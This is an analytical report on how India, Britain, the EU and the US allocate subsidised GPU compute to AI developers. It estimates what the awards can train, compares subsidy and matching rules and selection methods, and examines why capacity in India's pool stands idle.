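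Foundation-model developers most likely pay no cash for their GPUs while they train and give up shares later. If those shares are eventually worth what the state spent, the long-run subsidy is small. The main benefit to the company is that it can start training before raising the money. According to veda.ng, the parliamentary papers do not include Sarvam's terms, so the split between grant and investment remains uncertain.

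### From GPU-hours to models

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that developers usually use for training. In a large run, chips often wait for data, and 40 percent of the maximum is a good result. On that assumption,

one H100-hour = 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

The rule of six operations per parameter per token then shows what an award can train. Only the parameters that each token uses count, which means all of them in a dense model but only some in a mixture-of-experts model such as A.X K1.

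The same number of GPU-hours can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter produce the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers now often train smaller models on far more text than that, because smaller models are cheaper to run. The table gives the size of a dense model under each approach.

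| Award | GPU-hours | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Parameters, with 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Fast Lane maximum, UK open-call minimum | 50,000 | 7 × 10²² | 24 billion | 1.2 billion |
| A million hours, for comparison | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | 110 billion | 24 billion |
| UK open-call maximum | 1.4 million | 2 × 10²⁴ | 130 billion | 33 billion |
| Sarvam | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 460 billion | 430 billion |

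The European figure comes from EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a route for small companies that promises approval within four working days. Companies must use the 50,000 GPU-hours within three months, which is enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for that period. The British figures come from the *AI open access call* (2026), which offered time on Isambard-AI. Some European machines still use older chips, on which the same number of hours would train smaller models than the table shows.

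Even on recent chips, these sizes are optimistic. A.X K1 would have needed about 1.4 million GPU-hours at 40 percent efficiency. It took 1.8 to 2.7 million on H200s, which do arithmetic at the same speed as H100s, so its actual efficiency was about 20 to 30 percent. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run efficiently than dense ones, but a team training its first large model can probably expect similar losses.

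Recent Indian models show what awards of these sizes can train. According to *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost* (Agarwal, 2025), BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay, trained its 2.9-billion-parameter Param-1 model on 5 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 9 × 10²² FLOP, or 60,000 H100-hours, slightly more than the Fast Lane maximum. The Financial Express reported that Soket's EKA-1, which the government unveiled in November 2026, has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. If it is a dense model, it needed about 810,000 H100-hours.

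At the monthly price for an H100, EKA-1's final run would have cost about ₹109 million, or 7 percent of the ₹1.62 billion that the government approved for Soket's compute. Sarvam's award was similarly generous. Its larger model has 106 billion parameters, and training a dense model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would have taken a quarter of the award. Sachdeva's *From Proposals to Products* notes that Sarvam's is a mixture-of-experts model, so it would have needed less. Both awards leave plenty of GPU-hours for experiments, failed runs and other models, and a company without much experience will need many of them.

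BharatGen has since received much more. According to Mint's *BharatGen is India’s highest-funded AI entity after receiving $112 mn from govt*, the ministry approved 13,642 Nvidia GPUs for 12 months, at an estimated cost of ₹8.6 billion. If all of them were H100s running around the clock, they would provide about 120 million hours and 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That works out to only ₹72 an hour, about half the monthly rate for an H100, so presumably many of the chips are cheaper models or BharatGen will not have all of them for the whole year. At the normal H100 price, the money would buy about 64 million hours, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

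These are large amounts of compute by the standards of a few years ago. Sarvam's whole award, if spent on one model, would roughly match common estimates for the original GPT-4, released in 2023, and would exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP above which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 20 times Sarvam's award. That is about 350 million H100-hours, which would cost ₹47 billion at India's monthly price, slightly more than the IndiaAI Mission's computing budget for all five years.

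### Pretraining or adapting

Most developers do not need to train a model from scratch. Consider a company that wants a 30-billion-parameter model for Indian legal work and rents H100s at the monthly price of ₹134.10:

| Approach | H100-hours | Full price | After a 40 percent subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain a dense model on 10 trillion tokens | 1.25 million | ₹168 million | ₹101 million |
| Continue training an open-weight model on 100 billion tokens of Indian text | 12,500 | ₹1.7 million | ₹1.0 million |
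| Fine-tune an open-weight model on 2 billion tokens of court judgments | 250 | ₹34,000 | ₹20,000 |

The subsidy saves the company ₹67 million if it pretrains and about ₹13,000 if it fine-tunes. Pretraining is still 5,000 times as expensive as fine-tuning, because the percentage discount is the same for both. Leaving aside data and staff costs, the subsidy changes the company's choice only if a pretrained model would be worth between about ₹101 million and ₹168 million more to it than a fine-tuned one. Below that range, pretraining is a bad investment even with the discount, and above it the company would have pretrained anyway.

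India offers different terms to the companies it has selected. If a foundation-model developer pays no cash for GPUs while a company adapting someone else's model pays 60 percent of the price, pretraining becomes much more attractive. That may suit a government that wants domestic models for reasons of sovereignty. Pretraining also lets a developer choose all the data and design the tokens around Indian scripts. Many foreign models split text in these scripts into small fragments, which makes each sentence slower and more expensive to process.

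For an ordinary business these advantages rarely justify the cost, especially when a foreign open-weight model may have been trained with more compute than any Indian award could provide. Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer of the IT company Judge Group India, told Singh in *India's AI compute race* that his organisation mainly uses GPUs for fine-tuning and inference, and that building a large language model from scratch is impractical for many start-ups. He considers finding good data and experienced staff a bigger long-term problem than getting chips. The IndiaAI Mission has allotted about 44 percent of its budget to compute and 2 percent to its datasets platform. For a language with little written material online, the government might get a better model by spending some of the compute money on collecting text and speech.

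### The bill after training

Training is a one-off expense, but inference costs grow with the number of users. Inference skips the correction step, so each token takes about a third as much arithmetic as in training. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens will therefore have used as much arithmetic for inference as for training once it has processed 30 trillion tokens for users. A popular product can reach that point quickly, and the award that paid for training does not cover inference.

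India's 40 percent subsidy covers inference, unlike South Korea's pool. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, estimated that training uses about 80 percent of the GPU-hours in India. More than 60 percent of the start-ups requesting access, however, want GPUs for inference. Both can be true because a few training jobs use so many hours.

Subsidised inference is risky for a company that bases its prices on the subsidised cost. When a 40 percent subsidy ends, the company's cost per GPU-hour rises by two thirds. Kate told Singh that companies selling AI services often promise customers a fixed price for a long period, so a sudden cost increase is hard to absorb. A training subsidy carries less of this risk because the developer keeps the finished model. But it gives developers a reason to train smaller models for longer, because that shifts more of the total cost to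 training, which the state helps pay for.

### Prices in 2026 and the value of a firm booking

When India set its first prices in early 2025, officials compared them with a global rate of $2.50 to $3 an hour, according to a release from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. In February 2026 the government was still comparing its prices with a similar rate, more than ₹200 an hour.

The market then tightened. Rental prices for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months earlier in 2026, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. The cloud company CoreWeave raised its prices and extended its minimum contracts from one year to three. The article is an opinion piece by an employee of io.net, which runs a marketplace for GPU time and benefits from the belief that small firms struggle elsewhere. Even so, CoreWeave's three-year minimum would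 be an obstacle for a start-up that needs GPUs for two months.

A 50 percent price rise can cancel most of a subsidy. If the state pays 40 percent of the new price, the developer still pays 90 percent of the old one. A voucher for a fixed sum buys a third fewer hours after the same rise. India's fixed bid prices protect users better, as long as suppliers keep offering GPUs at those prices.

A developer may also be unable to get GPUs at any affordable price. The TechRadar article describes a start-up that had signed a contract for GPUs and then learned it would have to wait another three months because a larger customer had offered three times as much. Delays are expensive because a company still has to pay its staff. Suppose a start-up spends ₹10 million a month on salaries and needs ₹50 million of GPU time. A 40 percent subsidy saves it ₹20 million, but if its engineers can do little without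 the GPUs, a two-month wait wastes the same amount in salaries.

Public pools don't always offer this certainty either. Kate said that India's seven-day limit on leases puts fine-tuning runs at risk, and that founders want predictable access more than cheaper compute. The limit evidently does not apply to the largest awards, since Sarvam had its GPUs for six months. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, pointed to past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, an older state-run AI supercomputer, and argued that reliable service is as important as buying hardware. In Britain, the government can pause a project on Isambard-AI for urgent national work, though it promises as much notice as possible.

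Waiting does have an advantage, because training methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, waiting six months lowers the compute bill by about as much as a 40 percent subsidy. Each halving could plausibly have taken 5 to 14 months, so the equivalent wait could be about 4 to 10 months. If the trend has continued, a developer starting in December 2026 would need about 3 million GPU-hours to match a model trained in 2025 with all 17.9 million of Sarvam's GPU-hours.

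It is hard to justify subsidising a model that merely catches up with existing ones, because the same result will soon cost much less. It is easier to justify subsidising work whose value depends on timing, or training a team that will still be useful when the model is out of date.

### Britain's matching rule

Britain charges nothing for time on Isambard-AI, so the subsidy rate on each GPU-hour is 100 percent. But under the *AI open access call*, compute may make up only a certain share of a company's project, and the company must fund the rest. If the maximum share is *c*, then

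other spending = value of compute × (1 − *c*) ÷ *c*.

For a small firm developing a new product, which the rules call experimental development, the subsidy can cover at most 45 percent of project costs. A firm that receives £1 million of compute must therefore spend at least about £1.22 million (£1 million × 0.55 ÷ 0.45) on other project costs.

| Type of project | Company size | Maximum share for compute | Other spending needed for £1 million of compute |
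|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility study or industrial research | Micro or small | 70 percent | £0.43 million |
| Feasibility study or industrial research | Medium | 60 percent | £0.67 million |
| Experimental development | Micro or small | 45 percent | £1.22 million |
| Experimental development | Medium | 35 percent | £1.86 million |

Academic organisations are exempt from the limits, which exist to keep the awards within British subsidy law. The limits also give companies a reason not to waste the GPU-hours, because their own money is at stake.

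Eligible costs include software development and staff training, so a company that already employs a team of engineers may meet the requirement without extra spending. Two founders with no investors would find it much harder. If the government valued a GPU-hour at £2, the smallest award would be worth £100,000, and a small firm would need about £122,000 of other spending for experimental development. For the largest award, it would need £3.4 million.

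Soket could not have met these terms with the funding it had announced. Under the 45 percent limit, its ₹1.62 billion of compute would have required almost ₹2 billion of other spending, but the state approved about ₹146 million for its other costs and private investors added roughly ₹560 million. India's approach lets a company with little money of its own attempt a large model, while Britain's favours companies that investors have already funded. Those companies are also the most likely to have been able to rent GPUs without help.

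## Who receives the hours

A company that can meet Britain's matching rule still has to win an award. Some pools serve applicants in order of arrival, while others use reviewers, a lottery or officials' judgement. Each method favours a different kind of developer, and Britain uses all four for one national pool. The table draws on Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* (a guide for users of the Bristol supercomputer), the *Cloud access call* (2026), the *AI open access call* and *Procurement* by Sovereign AI, the British government's venture fund for AI start-ups.

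| Route | Award | Open to | How applicants get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Researchers in universities, companies and other bodies | Rolling applications, quick assessment |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours over 3 months | Small and medium-sized organisations | Rolling applications, quick assessment |
| Cloud pilot (July 2026) | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Small and medium-sized companies | Scoring, with a ballot if too many apply |
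| AI open access (closed July 2026) | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Researchers and developers in priority fields of science | Review by other applicants, then a partial lottery |
| Sovereign AI | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | A few start-ups of strategic importance | Officials choose |

### First come, first served

The simplest method is to serve applicants in order of arrival. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* lists an entry-level route called Playground that works this way. Start-ups and newcomers whose applications qualify get access within two working days, along with help using the machine. Fast Lane probably works in much the same way, since its four-day approvals leave little time to compare applications.

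These routes suit a small firm that has a model to test this month and nobody to write a long proposal. They work less well when demand exceeds supply, because a mediocre project then beats a good one that applies a few days later. Developers who already know the staff at a computing centre also tend to hear about new capacity first. Small awards limit the hours wasted on a poor choice. For requests above Fast Lane's limit of 50,000 GPU-hours, EuroHPC JU uses a Large Scale route with several cut-off dates, so that it can compare the applications that arrive in each period.

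According to *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, a guide from the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, all three industrial routes are free to small and medium-sized AI companies, while other industrial users pay for what they use. A separate science track is also free, and larger companies can use it if they join an EU-funded research project. EuroHPC JU's list of calls does not break down winners by company size or country, so it is hard to tell whether start-ups far from the big machines get much of the computing time.

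India's portal falls somewhere in between. According to Singh, decisions depend on the applicant's eligibility, the hours it requests and the subsidy it needs, and larger requests get an extra review. Omprakash Subbarao of the Indian Institute of Science's research arm told Singh that pure first-come, first-served allocation could favour institutions that already have staff to write proposals and handle administration. This is probably truer of schemes with long forms than of something like Playground, but staff also help institutions apply quickly, and a university with a research office can have an application ready on the first morning.

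### Applicants who review each other

Britain asked applicants for its larger scientific awards to judge one another's proposals. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder, first checked that each proposal met the rules, then sent every applicant up to five others to score. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) says that reviewers have three to four weeks, and that anyone who misses the deadline will have their own application disqualified. UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), written for an earlier British route, says that applicants who don't justify their scores may also be disqualified.

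Applicants who review their rivals' proposals have a reason to mark them down. To remove this incentive, UKRI divides the proposals into pools with separate budgets and has applicants review only proposals from other pools. A harsh score can then free hours for another applicant in the reviewed pool, but never for the reviewer. UKRI also never has two applicants from the same institution review each other, which prevents the easiest exchange of favours.

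The scores put each proposal in one of three tiers. Suppose a pool has 2 million GPU-hours and the top-tier proposals total 1.5 million. Those proposals all receive their hours, and a lottery among the middle-tier proposals allocates the remaining 500,000. If the top-tier proposals total more than 2 million, UKRI can hold a lottery among them instead. Bottom-tier proposals receive nothing in either case. UKRI and the government department in charge make the final decision.

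The case for a lottery is that reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but cannot reliably rank 20 decent ones. Choosing between near-equals by a fraction of a point rewards polished writing or a famous name, while a lottery gives each the same chance. A lottery may also help applicants who request fewer hours, since a request for 1.4 million would not fit into the 500,000 hours left over in the example.

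The *AIRR compute opportunity AI for Science* had used a panel of independent experts instead of asking applicants to review each other's proposals. A panel can compare all the proposals, but the organisers have to recruit it, and its members have more to read as applications increase. When applicants do the reviewing, the number of reviewers grows with the number of proposals. Academics are used to reviewing proposals and showing their plans to possible competitors, but this is a burden for small companies, which have to spare an engineer to read five proposals.

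The selection criteria also favour experienced applicants. Applicants had to describe their previous use of GPUs and show that they could not make further progress without more of them. This is reasonable to ask of someone who wants a million GPU-hours, but it means newcomers have to go through Gateway or Rapid Access first.

The call offered about 8 million GPU-hours, enough for 160 projects of the minimum size or five of the maximum. Its predecessor, the Innovator route, capped awards at 150,000 GPU-hours, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. The maximum award has grown more than ninefold.

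Britain's cloud pilot for small companies relies more heavily on chance. Officials planned to score applications on national benefit, likely impact, the difference public support would make and the team's ability to deliver. If far too many companies applied, officials would screen them only on national benefit and ability to deliver, then draw about 20 winners by ballot. Companies had one week in July 2026 to apply, which favoured those already following the programme.

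A ballot would also make it easier to tell whether the subsidy made a difference. This is normally hard because the companies that win a subsidy were more promising to begin with. If a ballot picks the winners from a list of suitable companies, the losers are otherwise similar, and a later gap between the two groups is probably due to the GPUs. The department could make this comparison because it expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in its surveys too. With only twenty winners, though, it could detect only a large effect.

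### Research merit

The American NAIRR pilot selects research and teaching projects on merit. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, with at least some in every state. ACCESS, the National Science Foundation's wider programme for sharing research computers, sorts requests by size. Someone with a first project fills in a short request and gets a quick answer, while large requests compete in a full review.

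Merit review helps people whose work other experts recognise as good, including those whose results have no commercial value. It also helps universities that are already strong. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at "R1" universities, the most research-intensive class in the United States, made up about 71 percent of the users of the country's shared research computers and received roughly three quarters of the computing time.

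These two percentages imply that the average R1 user received about a fifth more computing time than the average user elsewhere. That difference is too small for reviewers to be the main cause of the imbalance, most of which comes from who became a user at all. The figures also cover years before NAIRR, which may have done better.

Allen and Taufer attribute part of the gap to the effort of applying. A researcher at a rich university has staff to help with proposals and more time free from teaching, while one at a small college may write the whole proposal alone in the evenings. The awards that rich universities win then pay for equipment and partnerships that strengthen their next application. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a permanent NAIRR operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. Its organisers are still working out how the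 permanent resource will operate, so they can make applying easier.

### Britain's strategic start-ups

Sovereign AI works more like an investor than a research funder. Officials look for companies that matter to Britain's capabilities, could plausibly grow, do technically ambitious work and need a lot of compute. This suits firms that can argue convincingly that they matter nationally. At its launch in April 2026, the fund gave computing time to six companies: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Computer Weekly's *UK’s Sovereign AI supports supercomputing and drug discovery AI startups* reported that the fund was talking to about 30 more.

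Demand was far higher than that. According to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026), more than 200 applications arrived in three months and asked for over 67 million GPU-hours. If all of Isambard-AI's GPUs ran all year, they would deliver

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours.

The start-ups alone had asked for about 17 months of the entire machine's time. Dawn, the Cambridge supercomputer, had 1,024 GPUs before its recent expansion, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Those GPUs add only another 9 million GPU-hours a year.

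The 67 million figure probably overstates what the companies need. Applicants pay nothing for the hours, so they have little reason to ask for fewer, and Sovereign AI had not yet assessed the quality of the projects. Even so, the average request was about 335,000 GPU-hours, a third of the one-million-hour maximum. If all 36 companies that had won time or were in talks in April each received the maximum, they would use three quarters of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. In June the fund said it would double the compute available to start-ups, but its announcement did not include a total in GPU-hours.

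Universities were the heaviest users of the British pool in its early phase. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities. About two fifths of all users said the pool had led to new innovations, products or services. Users were judging something they received for free, so their answers warrant some caution.

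The evaluation also found that capacity had been sufficient early on but was starting to look tight as the Sovereign AI awards began. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*, by contrast, describes every call for time on Isambard-AI as oversubscribed. Both can be right, because each call has its own budget of hours, which can run out while the machine still has room. The university also has an interest in showing strong demand for a machine it runs.

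Forecasts of future demand are much less reliable. In a second report for the British government, the consultancy Technopolis estimates current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and forecasts 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 percent of today's demand. But 15 percent of 33 billion is about 5 billion GPU-hours a year, a hundred times what Isambard-AI can deliver. The percentage presumably describes something other than hours, such as survey respondents' answers, and those respondents were disproportionately users of national facilities.

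### India's two programmes

India selects foundation-model developers separately from ordinary users. It received more than 500 proposals for foundation models and chose four start-ups in the first phase, according to Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs* reported that Sarvam was the first chosen, from the 67 applicants at the time. By August 2026 the government had selected 20 proposals, at most 4 percent of those it received.

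Sarvam received most of the early subsidies and GPUs. By mid-2025 India had paid out ₹111.85 crore (₹1.12 billion) in GPU subsidies, of which Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore, or 88 percent, according to Outlook Business. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on a smartphone brand's user forum, reports that Sarvam had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated so far, or 93 percent.

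According to the same report, a government user had a little over ₹11 crore in subsidies. That user and Sarvam together had about 98 percent of the money. An early-stage researcher received a subsidy of ₹113.60, about the price of an hour on an average GPU in the pool.

If the state paid Sarvam's whole bill, as seems likely, the company's share of public spending was closer to 95 percent. But these figures come from the first months of the scheme, when only one big award had gone through. BharatGen and Soket have since received awards, and Sarvam's award is only about a fifth of the total for all three. Its dominance was therefore temporary, though a few developers still receive most of the money.

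The ordinary programme looks much broader. In March 2026 Jitin Prasada, a minister of state, gave parliament a breakdown of 190 approved projects, which *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026) reproduces:

| Type of user | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 | 41 percent |
| Start-ups and small firms | 46 | 24 percent |
| Early-stage start-ups | 30 | 16 percent |
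| Universities and researchers | 27 | 14 percent |
| Students | 5 | 3 percent |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2 percent |

Start-ups and small firms of all kinds had 40 percent of the projects, about as many as the government. It is surprising that public bodies are at the top of a scheme the government promotes mainly as help for start-ups and researchers. One of them is Bhashini, the government's translation service, for which the supplier Yotta received an order for 200 H100s in May 2025, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Abhijeet Kate, the cloud consultant, told Singh that the pool works well for government projects that have to keep their data in the country. Students and early-stage researchers, who have the fewest alternatives, had only nine projects between them.

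*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reported that the total had risen to 237 projects by August. Their 9.3 million GPU-hours average about 39,000 per project, slightly less than the limit of Europe's Fast Lane. If these figures exclude the foundation-model awards, Sarvam received nearly twice as much computing time as all 237 projects combined.

### Spread the hours or concentrate them?

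Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, thinks India should give its subsidised GPUs to "a few deserving players". He told Singh that scale brings disproportionate rewards in frontier AI. Subbarao would rather start with small awards for many people. Researchers working on Indian languages or AI safety would get a basic allocation with very little paperwork. Start-ups with products of public value would get some hours at first and more if they produced results.

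The argument for concentrating GPU-hours is that some projects are worthless at half the size. If India had divided Sarvam's 17.9 million GPU-hours equally among the 237 projects, each would have had about 75,000. That is enough to train a model with 1.8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, whereas the undivided award could train one with about 430 billion parameters on the same number of tokens. The 237 small general-purpose models would largely duplicate one another, while a single good one can serve every hospital, court and start-up in the country if its developer lets them use it. Concentrating the hours may therefore even spread the benefits more widely.

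Extra compute has diminishing returns. The curves that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their training runs imply that ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the error that further training could remove. Even so, a slightly lower error can be the difference between a model that writes working code and one that doesn't. A large award is therefore worth most when it takes a model past some useful level that no free model has reached. That is hard to achieve with a national language model when developers can download strong foreign ones.

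Sarvam recently announced that it would offer a service for running open-weight models, including several from China. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, say this started a debate about whether a company with preferential access to state GPUs should build a business around foreign models. They consider the question legitimate but blame Sarvam less than government policy, which they say has picked champions without building the industry around them. The service suggests that a domestic model alone was not enough to build the business on, though it does not necessarily mean that Sarvam's own models have failed, since customers like to have a choice.

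Concentrating the hours also works only if officials choose well before anyone knows which company will succeed. Splitting the hours equally among four companies gives the government four chances to find a good one. But if a useful result takes at least a million hours, four companies with 250,000 each will produce nothing useful. The right number of recipients therefore depends on what they are trying to build.

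Many useful projects need far less computing time than a language model. Bristol's list of users includes a University of Manchester team that adapted Nvidia's weather model to map British air pollution. The project needed eight GPUs for two days, or 384 GPU-hours. Another group used 50,000 GPU-hours to build and test more than 600 financial forecasting models, and a third, which is building models for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish, had used more than half a million. The maximum Sovereign AI award is 2,600 times what the air pollution project needed.

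Prima Mente received that maximum award. According to the university, the company's Pleiades 2 model, which is meant to distinguish types of Alzheimer's disease, has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 80 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a dense model of that size on that much data would take about 33 million GPU-hours, even at good efficiency. One million hours would be enough only if the model used about 3 billion parameters for each token, or if it processed far less data than the description implies.

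Small awards also make a big difference to recipients. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. An award of 50,000 GPU-hours would run four GPUs continuously for 17 months. The need is spreading to new subjects. Technopolis found that references to AI in research grew fastest in the arts and humanities, where they more than tripled in five years.

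Small awards cost so little that governments can usually fund many of them and still make large ones. At the average price in India's first round, all 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects would cost about ₹1.1 billion, an eighth of BharatGen's award. India could double its small awards with little effect on its large ones. Small and large awards compete more directly for large blocks of linked GPUs than for money, because hundreds of small jobs can interfere with one big training run. A sensible pool would guarantee a modest share for small users and make developers earn large awards in stages. Subbarao's plan is close to this, and Britain already has most of the stages.

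### Who is left out

Britain's Sovereign AI fund requires serious AI research in the country and will pay the legal fees of start-ups that choose to become British limited companies, according to Verdict's *UK announces Sovereign AI fund to fast-track domestic AI startups*. A founder from abroad can therefore qualify. A subsidiary of a large foreign group finds it harder to qualify in the EU, whose definition of a small or medium-sized company also counts the staff and turnover of a controlling parent. The ten-person Paris office of a large American technology company, for example, counts as large and has to pay for time on EuroHPC machines.

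The largest foreign companies can still take part as research partners. Nvidia worked with the Manchester team on its pollution model, and Anthropic joined the UK AI Security Institute in a study, run on Isambard-AI, of how easily someone can corrupt a model's training data. A foreign company with 300 employees and no university contacts is in a worse position because it is too big for the free routes and has no research partner to invite it.

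Applicants without grant-writing staff have trouble almost everywhere, and more competition makes it worse. The National Science Foundation funded 19 percent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 percent, so an average applicant would now have to write more than five proposals to win one grant, up from fewer than four. These are research grants, not GPU awards, but the same people usually need both. Short deadlines add to the problem. A $293 million US Department of Energy programme for AI in science gave applicants about six weeks for the first phase, which favours teams that already have partners.

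Some of this is easy to fix. Britain's cloud pilot used multiple-choice questions and short answers, and told applicants they didn't have to fill the space. It also offers winners help from research software engineers, which matters to a team that has never run a job on hundreds of GPUs. But a simple form doesn't help a company that never hears about a one-week application window.

These schemes are least suited to firms that need GPUs to serve customers, although by Kate's estimate such firms make up most of the start-ups that request access in India. A chatbot company needs its GPUs every hour for as long as it has users. One server with eight GPUs uses about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, more than Fast Lane offers, and the company will need the same again the next year. Britain's open access call covers only research and development, for a year at most. India does subsidise inference, but a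 company can hardly promise its customers reliable service on a seven-day lease.

Governments have good reasons to be careful about subsidising inference. A training run ends, but an inference subsidy could continue for as long as the product exists, and it would help one company undercut another that pays full price. A predictable commercial contract may be more useful to a chatbot start-up than a public award. India's pool could offer something close to that by letting companies book GPUs for a year at the fixed bid price without further subsidy.

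## Why capacity stands idle while applicants wait

British start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours in three months, while Indian suppliers have so few customers at home that the government is letting them look abroad. The contrast is smaller than it seems because the British requests were for free time on public machines, while the Indian official who complained about uptake was talking about GPUs that people actually rent. Most ordinary users in India pay at least 60 percent of the price.

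India also has to find users for many more GPUs than Britain does. In early March 2026, Indian users were running 7,418 of the pool's GPUs, more than the 6,472 that Britain's two supercomputers had in total before the Cambridge expansion.

### Offered, installed, awarded, used

The 7,418 figure comes from a letter that IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, sent to its suppliers. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng reproduces three totals from it. The table also includes the December 2025 estimate of working GPUs.

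| Quantity | What it counts | GPUs in India |
|---|---|---|
| Offered | Chips that suppliers have promised at the agreed price | 33,099 |
| Installed | Chips that work and are ready to rent | About 25,000 |
| Awarded | Chips that IndiaAI has assigned to a user | 12,638 |
| Used | Chips that a user is running | 7,418 |

Only 22 percent of the promised GPUs were in use. If the December estimate still held in March, about 8,100 of the others were not yet working, 12,400 were working but had no user, and 5,200 had a user who wasn't running them. telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow installation, slow allocation and the finances of the companies that want the GPUs.

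The number of GPUs on offer can rise quickly because suppliers only have to promise them. In March 2025 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), parliament's upper house, that bidders had offered 14,517 GPUs. The total had passed 45,000 by June 2026, and *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation* reports a total of 62,000 and a goal of 200,000.

Installation takes time. According to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, suppliers had installed about half of the 34,333 GPUs from the first two rounds by June 2025. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that Jio Platforms and CtrlS had installed none, while the much smaller E2E Networks said all of its roughly 1,256 GPUs had been ready on the first day.

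The result depends heavily on the denominator. South Korea's 51.8 percent appears to be a share of the GPUs that the government had already allocated. On that basis, India's figure is 59 percent rather than 22 percent.

Other Indian counts conflict with the one in the letter. A month earlier, *Democratising Compute in India*, a blog post from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore think tank, reported 15,114 GPUs in use by just over 300 users, without naming a source. That figure may count GPUs that were assigned rather than in use. In August 2026 S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, put the number allocated to date at 10,571, according to The New Indian Express' *10,571 GPUs available for education institutes in TN to train students*. A running total should not be lower in August than in March, so officials are probably using more than one definition of an allocated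 GPU.

Even a well-run pool cannot keep every chip busy. In India's national supercomputing facilities, which serve scientists, GPU utilisation was about 60 percent in 2023 and 57 percent in 2024, according to BasisPoint Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*. Part of the reason is that a large job cannot start until all the GPUs it needs are free. If small jobs occupy 700 of a machine's 1,000 GPUs and a team needs 600 at once, the operator has to reserve the 300 free GPUs while the team waits, and add others as the small jobs finish. Short jobs can run on the reserved GPUs in the meantime, but only if they will end before the large job is due to start.

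### What India's 9.3 million hours leave out

The government's total of 9.3 million sanctioned GPU-hours makes the Indian pool look almost empty. Running all year, 38,000 GPUs would supply

38,000 × 8,760 ≈ 333 million GPU-hours,

and 9.3 million is 2.8 percent of that. But Sarvam's six-month award alone came to about 17.9 million hours. The 7,418 GPUs in use in March, running around the clock, would get through 9.3 million hours in 52 days, and the portal had been open for a year.

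The subsidy total also suggests that some hours are missing from the 9.3 million count. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* puts the subsidy allocated so far at ₹13.26 billion. Spread over 9.3 million hours, that would be about ₹1,420 an hour, ten times the full hourly price of an H100.

The numbers are consistent if the 9.3 million hours cover only the 237 ordinary projects. The awards to BharatGen, Sarvam and Soket come to about ₹12.7 billion if the state pays in full. A 40 percent subsidy on 9.3 million average-priced hours adds ₹0.4 billion, bringing the sum to within 1 or 2 percent of IndiaAI's total. The match is partly luck, since other model developers also have awards and IndiaAI's total is undated. Still, it is hard to see how the 9.3 million hours could include the big awards. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* also lists the 20 foundation-model proposals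 separately from the 237 projects.

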